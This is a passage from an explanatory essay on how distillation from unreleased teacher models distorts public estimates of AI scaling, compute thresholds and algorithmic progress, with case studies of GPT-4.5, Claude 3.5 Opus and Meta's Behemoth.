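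Outsiders can calculate only the student's slope, which would be 33 whatever the teacher scored. Suppose the teacher scored only 55, and better post-training brought the student up to 60. The teacher's slope would then be 5 instead of 15, but the public data would be the same. A steep slope among released models is therefore no evidence that a hidden teacher was a success.

Plotting the student's score against time makes progress look too slow. The developer's best score rose by 15 points in a year, but the public saw a rise of 10. Using the same accurate score for the student, one person could argue that extra compute has very large returns, and another could argue that progress is slowing down.

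### Scores that are too low and too late

The best released score is only a lower bound on the best score a developer has achieved, and better statistics can't change that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 update to its Capabilities Index, which now uses a Bayesian model to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. But these estimates cover only models that somebody has tested. In the example, even a perfectly measured score of 60 for the student is 5 points below the teacher's.

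The gap also makes progress appear to happen later than it did. Suppose the developer finished the teacher in January and released the student in July. Outsiders would conclude that the developer reached a score of 60 in July, although it had passed that score by January. The score of 65 would have no public date until a released model matched it.

Public datasets can also give a model a date before its training ended. Epoch AI dates the models in its database by publication, announcement or release, depending on which date is available. These dates usually fall after training ends, but Meta announced Behemoth while the model was still training.

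Wrong dates can badly distort estimates of how fast the compute needed for training falls. Suppose the developer in the example instead releases the teacher in June, a month before the student. A researcher who tracks the least compute needed for a score of 60 would see it fall fivefold in a month, from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. A researcher who knew that the teacher was finished in January would calculate a fivefold fall over six months, or 25-fold a year.

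Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions 5¹² as one of the absurd annual rates that this kind of analysis has produced. It attributes such rates to small datasets. Researchers often fit each line to only a handful of models, so two release dates that happen to fall close together can determine the result.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Release dates also don't reliably show which of two models is larger. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, but GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Continuing this trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.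 OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

Epoch AI has a different explanation. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. These methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though this estimate is rough and varies between benchmarks. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

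OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because this would have required more experiments and more training data while Anthropic was ahead in programming. If so, GPT-5's smaller training run shows that post-training was the better investment in 2025, not that larger models had stopped improving.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can't provide a sensible slope. If GPT-5 took half as much compute as GPT-4.5 and scored 10 points higher on some test, the formula would give −33 points per tenfold increase in compute. Nobody would conclude from this that using less compute improves a model. The slope of +33 in the invented example looks much more plausible, but it has the same flaw, because the developer's methods changed between the two models.

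The order also depends on which compute one counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. These spending figures come from press reports of OpenAI's projections and are quite uncertain.

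Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total compute should include that of a larger model that generated its training data. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, counting this way would make GPT-5's total larger than GPT-4.5's by definition. Epoch AI raises this as a general measurement problem and doesn't claim that OpenAI did this.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Over the same period, the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it 56-fold over the whole period. The trends differ because the models with the most compute, such as Behemoth, were often not the best. A researcher who follows only the best released models would therefore wrongly conclude that training runs had almost stopped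 growing.

### Uncounted teacher compute

Distillation can look much more efficient than it is if one leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The apparent 33-fold saving leaves out the training of BERT, which DistilBERT's developers needed as the teacher. Training both models took 103% of BERT's training compute, plus whatever it took to run BERT during distillation.

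Counting only the compute a teacher model uses to generate text leaves out most of the teacher's compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with GPT-4o used about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI considers this share unusually high, but it excludes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's data on training compute, which many researchers use, leave out the compute used to train teacher models. According to *Estimation*, a page that documents Epoch AI's method, a model's total includes the pretraining of any base model used as a component but excludes additional uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data. Under these rules, the total for a DeepSeek student built on a Qwen model would include Qwen's pretraining compute but none of the compute used to train its teacher, R1. The student in the invented example would be recorded at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,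 and Llama 4 Maverick's total would leave out a teacher that probably took many times as much compute as Maverick.

Training compute figures are often missing or very uncertain. One version of Epoch AI's database gives training compute for only 1,429 of 3,731 models. Estimates marked "confident" have a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, and for those marked "speculative" the factor is about 31. If the student's compute were three times the recorded amount, its slope would fall from 33 to 13. If it were a third of the recorded amount, the student would have used less compute than last year's model. Ordinary measurement error can therefore distort the slope between two models as much as omitting the teacher's compute does.

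Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. If the curve passed through last year's model, at 50 points and 10²⁵ FLOP, and rose by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a student that scored 60 would get an estimate of 10²⁵ × 10^(10/15), or about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than twice what the student used, but well under half the combined compute for the student and its teacher. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute. That would be circular because the researcher would mostly get back the slope of the fitted curve.

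### How regulators count the teacher

Governments face the same question because some rules for AI developers apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

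These duties can depend on whether a model's training compute includes its teacher's. Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. Its teacher, Behemoth, almost certainly exceeded the threshold, so including Behemoth's compute would put Maverick over it too. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation among the ways a developer could end up with a capable model below a legal threshold.

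Epoch AI says the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines also counted teacher models used for distillation. The paper supports counting teachers but, like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding open resources. If downloadable teachers such as DeepSeek-R1 counted as open resources, a model distilled from one could have a much lower official compute total than a model distilled from a private teacher, even if their training was similar.

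Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. They want regulators to use a compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For this purpose, it makes sense to add the teacher's full compute to every student's total, because each student may have gained dangerous abilities from the teacher.

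The same rule would mislead a researcher estimating a developer's total compute. Suppose the teacher in the invented example trains five students instead of one. The developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for the teacher and another 10²⁶ for the five students combined, or 2 × 10²⁶ in total. If each student's record includes all of the teacher's compute, the five records add up to 6 × 10²⁶. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would fix the total, but then each student's record would change whenever the developer trained another student.

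### Scale that looks like better algorithms

Leaving out the teacher also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. In the invented example, last year's methods would need about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score of 60. The student reached that score with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a researcher would conclude that training had become 2.3 times as efficient in a year.

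But the developer's ordinary training hasn't become more efficient. The teacher scored exactly as expected for a model of its size trained with last year's methods. Counting both models, the developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce a model that scored 60, which is 2.6 times what it would have needed to train one directly. It might still do this because the student takes less compute to run. Distillation is useful, and anyone who already has the teacher gets the 2.3-fold saving in training compute, but a developer couldn't have made this saving without the larger model.

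AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a similar process explains much of the fall in the cost of running models. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) starts from an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that the cost of running open models of a given quality falls about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, developers use them to make better small models, which then reach scores that used to require a large one. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

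A commenter objected that distillation should reduce costs only once. The first distilled models are much better than other small models. After that, every new small model has a teacher, so small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Google's Flash models, for example, should improve about as much from one generation to the next as the corresponding Pro models do.

Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer, better version into one with 40 billion. The two smaller models get the same scores, but Bob's costs 60% less to run because he started with a better teacher. Costs can therefore keep falling as long as the teachers keep improving, even if the method of distillation stays the same. The commenter largely accepted this.

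The reply shows that distillation could produce a continuing trend, but not how much of the actual trend it explains. Overtraining can also allow a smaller model to replace a large one, without any teacher. Bob's method has limits too, because a teacher can be too strong for its student and a small model has limited capacity. Byrnes also doesn't separate teachers that improved because they were larger from those that improved because of better data, and only the former would be a hidden return to scale. He says he has no experience training language models.

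Large differences in efficiency can also arise without distillation. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 that used about ten times the compute on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions. None of these models learned from a teacher model. Byrnes replied that Gopher may have had better data, since its training set contained about 20 times as much text from books, but that the cause could just as easily be unpublished methods or better-tuned settings at DeepMind. He didn't consider the comparison strong evidence for either explanation.

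### Estimates of catching up

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The team combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of several score levels, it found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time.

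The median line implied the required compute fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. An earlier, widely cited estimate for pretraining between 2012 and 2023 was only threefold a year. After considering other evidence, the team settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The team deliberately included distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. This is reasonable for predicting how soon a rival will match today's best model, but it means that some of the measured saving comes from teacher models whose compute isn't counted. As a check, the team compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But Alibaba had used its two largest Qwen3 models to teach the smaller ones, so this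 comparison also leaves out the teachers' compute.

A critic first argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the team removed them, the median stayed the same and the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the estimate was too high. Developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more for each answer. The method is also very unstable, with the lines for individual score levels implying rates from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

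Leaving out closed models could bias the estimate in either direction. If outsiders don't know about the teacher in the invented example, the student is the first model they see reach 60, so they miss the fivefold fall in compute from teacher to student. But if an efficient closed model is left out because it has no compute estimate, and an inefficient public model appears to reach a score first, the fall in compute to the next efficient model will look too steep. The team acknowledged this second problem for Grok 3, since OpenAI's o1 may have reached the same level earlier with less compute.

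Other methods don't give a precise answer either. Epoch AI reviewed estimates of algorithmic progress that ranged, with their error margins, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, training would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far more than the changes in their design could explain. Better data, including synthetic data and distillation, could account for part of the difference.

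Distillation probably can't explain all of the apparent progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. These exclusions are imperfect, since developers often don't say whether a model was distilled. A second process, which doesn't require a hidden model, can make scaling look like a stream of new algorithms.

Some inventions help more as models get larger. In one experiment cited by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. A developer that adopted the transformer once and then only increased its compute each year would therefore seem to keep making algorithmic progress. The experiment is far too small to establish the 20,000-fold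 figure, because it covers LSTMs only below 10¹⁷ FLOP.

It is uncertain how much compute distillation itself saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. These models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on the MATH test. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. The article concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold.

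A several-fold saving from distillation would be large enough to distort a comparison between two models a year apart, but if it happened only once, it would matter less for a six-year trend. Byrnes's argument about ever-better teachers is therefore important, because such teachers would allow distillation to contribute to the trend again each year.

### Constant gaps, changing gaps and robust trends

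In the invented example, the slope of 33 is so far off because the developer began to withhold its teacher that year. Suppose that next year it withholds another teacher, which took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and scores 80, and releases a student that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 75. Recorded compute rises tenfold from one student to the next and the score rises by 15 points, so outsiders get the correct slope even though they still know nothing about either teacher.

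The line through the two students has the right slope, but it is about 5.5 points too high for a given amount of recorded compute and 5 points below the developer's best model on a given date. A constant gap therefore shifts a trend line without changing its slope. If the gap instead widened by 5 points a year, the public would see a gain of 10 points a year while the developer gained 15.

A constant release delay of six months makes every public date six months late but doesn't change the apparent speed of progress. If the delay grows from zero to six months within one year, the public sees only six months of progress that year, half the true rate. If it grows by the same amount over five years, the public sees four and a half years of progress, an error of only 10%. When delays get shorter, as they seem to have done since GPT-4, progress looks faster than it is.

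Trends over many years are much more reliable than apparent accelerations or slowdowns over a few months. Public models also give firm lower bounds on capability. If a released model scores 60 on a benchmark in July, somebody had a model at least that good by July. Public counts of very large training runs are also minimums. One edition of Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* counts 33 such models, but it includes only those that developers have publicly disclosed.

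The price of a given level of performance is also reliable, because customers pay it whether or not the model had a teacher, but it doesn't show why the price fell. Controlled experiments measure the effect of size itself better than comparisons between products do. DeepMind's team knew the size and data of each of the 400 models behind the Chinchilla formula, so no hidden teacher could have distorted the result. But such experiments are usually much smaller than commercial training runs.

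Developers' total spending on compute is another trend that doesn't depend on which models they release. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. This is good evidence that the companies are buying far more compute, but weaker evidence that they are training far larger models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

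## Did withheld models explain the slowdown reported in late 2024?

Withheld models probably explain only a small part of the slowdown. By late 2024, customers had waited more than a year and a half for a model dramatically better than GPT-4. Companies could have caused that wait by keeping their best models private. But employees who knew the unreleased models told journalists that those were disappointing too, which secrecy can't explain. The dispute was about OpenAI's Orion, Google's next Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI later sold Orion as GPT-4.5, so outsiders could check much of what the press had reported about it. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and the argument about that model is based on only a few sentences.

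### The reports of November 2024

The technology news site The Information broke the story about Orion. In May, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he expected the model to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested it later described a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to a passage quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, such as coding.

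Bloomberg soon extended the story to all three companies in a report that NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September, and two people said the model had missed the company's target. Three people said the next Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations. Two people described difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said it did better on evaluations than the old Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

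The sources partly blamed a shortage of good training data. Orion had too little code to learn from, according to Bloomberg. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an overview from DeepLearning.AI, adds that OpenAI had pretrained Orion partly on synthetic data, which made the model too similar to earlier ones.

The same overview reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, which may have raised hopes too high. Finishing the run only quadruples the data, and the number of parameters stays the same. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, this cuts the data penalty by about 40% and leaves the size penalty unchanged.

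Smaller models had also raised the standard for new large ones. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, beat the older, more expensive Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks. By November, even the small Claude 3.5 Haiku matched Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens and the new Haiku cost $4, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. A new Opus therefore had to be good enough to justify its price when Haiku matched the old Opus at about one-nineteenth of the price.

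None of the companies confirmed the reports. Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic had removed from its website a promise that 3.5 Opus was "coming soon", and it called the removal a marketing decision to show only available models. In the podcast, Amodei said the company still planned to release the model but wouldn't give a date.

### The claim that Opus was a success

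In December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) gave a very different account in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well, with it scaling appropriately", but that Anthropic kept the model private and used it to improve Sonnet. Opus wrote training examples and helped supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Together with user data, this produced the "new Claude 3.5 Sonnet" of October 2024, which was much better than the June version and cost about the same to run, so Anthropic had no financial reason to sell Opus.

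The method is plausible. The distillation experiments suggest that a company that already has a strong model can use it in post-training with very little compute. But Patel and colleagues cite no source for the claim, named or anonymous, in the public part of their article, and they give no score for Opus. The improvement in Sonnet is weak evidence, because more post-training without a larger teacher could also have produced it.

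They also cite spending as evidence. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic, at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and other companies had similar plans. The people who approved these plans evidently expected more computing power to be worth the money. But companies use their chips for much more than pretraining, so the spending isn't good evidence of how one large model turned out.

The two accounts of Opus conflict less than they seem to, because a model can follow a scaling law exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it. If Chinchilla's training compute were increased tenfold, split evenly between parameters and data, its loss under the refitted formula would fall from 1.974 to 1.921, or by 2.7%. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. An engineer would call this scaling appropriately, but a manager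 who had hoped for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might not be satisfied, particularly if benchmark scores rose only a little.

Understanding AI made a similar point at the time. Everyone seemed to agree that Anthropic had trained the model but not released it, and both explanations could be true. But the newsletter argued that disappointment with the model was an important reason. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for the strongest version of o1, so some customers would clearly pay a lot for a better model. Anthropic could have sold a dramatically better Opus at a high price if it had one.

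This argument is good but not decisive. At the prices of the time, an Opus model cost five times as much as a Sonnet, so the more Sonnet improved by learning from Opus, the fewer customers would have paid for Opus. Its absence from the market suggests that it wasn't far ahead of the improved Sonnet, but it could still have been far ahead of the June version of Sonnet. Anthropic might also have lacked the chips to serve Opus.

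### What Amodei denied

In late January 2025, Amodei wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, "contrary to some rumors", Anthropic had not trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet "in any way" that relied on a larger or more expensive model. This is much better evidence than an unsourced article, because a named chief executive was making a specific claim about his own company's product. But the denial is harder to interpret because Anthropic had sold two different models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

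In the next sentence, Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. That fits the version released in June. The October version presumably had more training after that, since otherwise Anthropic could have released it in June. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which would also be June 2024. If he meant only the June version, his denial doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues, whose claim was about the October one.

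But there are also good reasons to think he meant both versions. He was answering rumours, and SemiAnalysis's prominent claim was about the October version. He also wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model in many evaluations, and Anthropic's latest Sonnet in January 2025 was the October version. His dates may refer to pretraining, which the two versions probably shared. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took him to be rejecting the story about synthetic data from Opus 3.5.

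It seems somewhat more likely that the denial covers both versions, since a denial covering only the June version would have been an odd response to a claim about its successor. Claude 3.5 Opus probably wasn't finished when Anthropic trained the June version. But Amodei didn't write "either version", which would have removed the doubt. The denial makes the SemiAnalysis claim a good deal less likely but doesn't refute it.

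Amodei also had a reason to leave larger models out of his account. He was arguing that DeepSeek's low training costs were less remarkable than they looked, because Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's" to train. If a larger model had helped produce Sonnet, critics could have asked him to add its cost. This is a reason to read his words closely, but not to assume they were false.

Taken literally, the denial covers Claude 3 Opus as well as 3.5 Opus. Claude 3 Opus went on sale in March 2024 at five times Sonnet's price and was almost certainly the larger model. "In any way" would rule out even using it to grade Sonnet's answers. If the denial is true in this literal sense, at least the June version of Sonnet outperformed a larger model through better data and training methods, without a larger teacher model.

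Amodei doesn't say in the essay how well 3.5 Opus performed. He does mention that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips on larger models that are unfinished or that "needed more than one try to get right". He was writing about DeepSeek and American companies in general, so he may not have had Opus in mind. If he did, the remark fits the report of a disappointing first attempt better than the claim that the model was a success.

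Outsiders still don't know how many parameters Claude 3.5 Opus had, how much data Anthropic trained it on or what it scored on any benchmark. They also don't know why Anthropic dropped a release that Amodei said in November 2024 was still planned, or whether the model contributed to the Claude 4 family in 2025. People have claimed both that it scaled well and that it disappointed, but only in a sentence or two and without showing their evidence.

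### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about five months after the initial round of training. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5 but that it never improved enough across the board (*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025). OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model". The company deleted that line within hours without explanation.

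GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model yet, but the company wouldn't disclose its size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Kahn mentions outside estimates of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI first released it to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because, Altman said, the company was "out of GPUs", the chips it needed to serve more people.

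OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
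| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, sometimes by a lot. On GPQA, GPT-4o got 46.4% of the questions wrong and GPT-4.5, the larger model, got 28.6% wrong, which is 38% fewer errors. In OpenAI's comparisons with GPT-4o, human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers 57% to 63% of the time. The reports about coding were too pessimistic, at least for the finished product. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45% on Aider's programming test and GPT-4o scored 23.1%. OpenAI spent months on post-training after the first reports, so the employees may have been right about the version they used.

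GPT-4.5 looked less impressive next to other companies' models. On the same programming test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60%, even without extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, yet it also slightly beat GPT-4.5 on AIME, with 39.2%. But it scored only 24.9% on SimpleQA. Size seems to have given GPT-4.5 a great deal of factual knowledge but not much of an advantage in mathematics or programming.

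The size of the gain also depends on which older model is compared with GPT-4.5. Patel and colleagues give a GPQA score of 39% for GPT-4 with web search. GPT-4.5's score of 71.4% is about 32 points higher, but GPT-4o had already achieved nearly half of that gain. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, users would have seen a large improvement.

In mid-April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July. Its replacement was the cheaper GPT-4.1, which a spokesperson said offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas, according to a TechCrunch story reposted by Ammon News. OpenAI wanted the computing capacity for future models. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for individual users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*. Some developers were unhappy, including one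 who wrote in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model was far better and that they would pay more for it.

### What the two explanations predict

A company gains from selling a large model alongside a smaller one only if customers value the improvement at more than the extra cost of serving it:

value of large model − value of small model > cost of large model − cost of small model

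People who say that large models worked but were uneconomic to sell think the right-hand side was too big. People who say that large models disappointed think the left-hand side was too small. When a company keeps a model private, outsiders learn at most that the inequality failed, and either side could be the reason. The explanations differ more in what they predict for models that do go on sale:

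| What outsiders can observe | If large models worked but cost too much | If large models disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| A large model stays private | Expected | Expected |
| Smaller models improve quickly | Expected, with the large model as a teacher | Expected, if training methods improve |
| Scores of a large model that goes on sale | Well ahead of smaller models with similar training, on most tasks | A small or uneven lead |
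| Demand at a high price | Some customers keep paying | Most customers prefer a cheaper model |
| The company's next steps | Sells large models when serving gets cheaper or customers' tasks get more valuable | Changes its methods or stops making models so large |

GPT-4.5 gives each explanation some support. It was clearly better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI said it was too expensive to keep serving to developers. But its lead over the best smaller models was uneven, and within weeks OpenAI offered a cheaper model that it considered as good or better for much of the same work. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and its advantage was too small for it to sell widely at that price.

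GPT-4.5 did poorly against o3-mini, but o3-mini had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Reasoning training doubled DeepSeek-V3's AIME score without making the model larger. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's success didn't test that expectation.

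Orion's disappointing performance does not show that larger models had stopped improving in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises later reporting by The Information that some changes to pretraining worked on small models but not on larger ones, and that OpenAI was running out of high-quality web text. A Chinchilla-style formula predicts the benefit of size when the quality of the data and the training method stay the same. If both got worse as OpenAI scaled up, Orion would perform worse than the formula predicted even though the formula was right.

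OpenAI's announcement also said the company had developed techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models", the reverse of the usual direction of distillation. OpenAI could still have distilled GPT-4.5 into GPT-4.1 afterwards. That would help explain how a cheaper model caught up so fast, but the timing alone doesn't show that this happened.

Behemoth fits the disappointment explanation better. Unnamed sources say Meta gave it up because it performed poorly. Serving costs don't convincingly explain the decision, because Meta normally lets people download its models, and whoever runs a downloaded model pays for the chips. Meta had already used Behemoth to teach Maverick, which shows that a company can use a model as a teacher and still find it disappointing. So even if Patel and colleagues were right that Anthropic used Opus to improve Sonnet, this wouldn't show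 that Opus had performed well.

Google's case doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Bloomberg's sources didn't say exactly which Gemini model had disappointed. In December 2024, Google began the Gemini 2.0 generation with the small Flash model, which it said outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. Learning from a strong unreleased model could have helped Flash, but so could other improvements in training.

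### The expensive models of 2026

By 2026, companies were selling expensive flagships alongside cheaper models that were nearly as capable. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale at twice the price of its Opus models and restored access about two weeks after the export control suspension, according to Geo News' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra at about five times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. The cost explanation predicts this once customers have tasks valuable enough to justify a better model, such as projects lasting days, which hardly anyone could have given a model in 2024. Anthropic's Dianne Penn recommended Fable 5 for "days-long, very autonomous projects" and Opus 5 for value, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic rolls out Opus 5 AI model in efficiency upgrade*.

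Fable 5 also carried a much smaller premium, which made it easier for customers to justify. It cost about $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as an Opus model but a third as much as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had cost at least 15 times as much as GPT-4o.

But cheaper models caught up about as fast as they had in 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), published about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, says Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 at half the price. On CursorBench, a programming test, Opus 5 was within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that model matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Unlike what happened with GPT-4.5, Anthropic continued to offer its expensive line, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with another Astra.

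This does not mean that high costs held back Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus. The 2026 models had two more years of work on reinforcement learning, training data and long tasks, and they often think for much longer before answering. Fable 5's price suggests that it is larger than the Opus models, but that doesn't show that its size made it good.

By a rough calculation, more than half of the progress could have come from sources other than higher training spending. In his 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that better algorithms, more efficient training and better hardware together increase what a company gets from each training dollar about fourfold every year. If this continued for two years and a company also spent ten times as much on training, its 2026 model would perform as if the company had spent 4 × 4 × 10 = 160 times as much in 2024. If performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase,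 the extra spending accounts for log 10 / log 160, or about 45%, of the gain. Even that 45% isn't all due to the number of parameters, because the company could spend the money on more data or more reinforcement learning instead.

The two effects are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning may work better on a larger base model, in which case part of the gain depends on both. To measure the contribution of size, a company would have to train a small and a large model with the same 2026 methods and publish the results. Comparing Fable 5 with a model from 2024 doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing it with Opus 5 doesn't either, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much those two models differ in size or training.

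### When an unseen model counts as evidence

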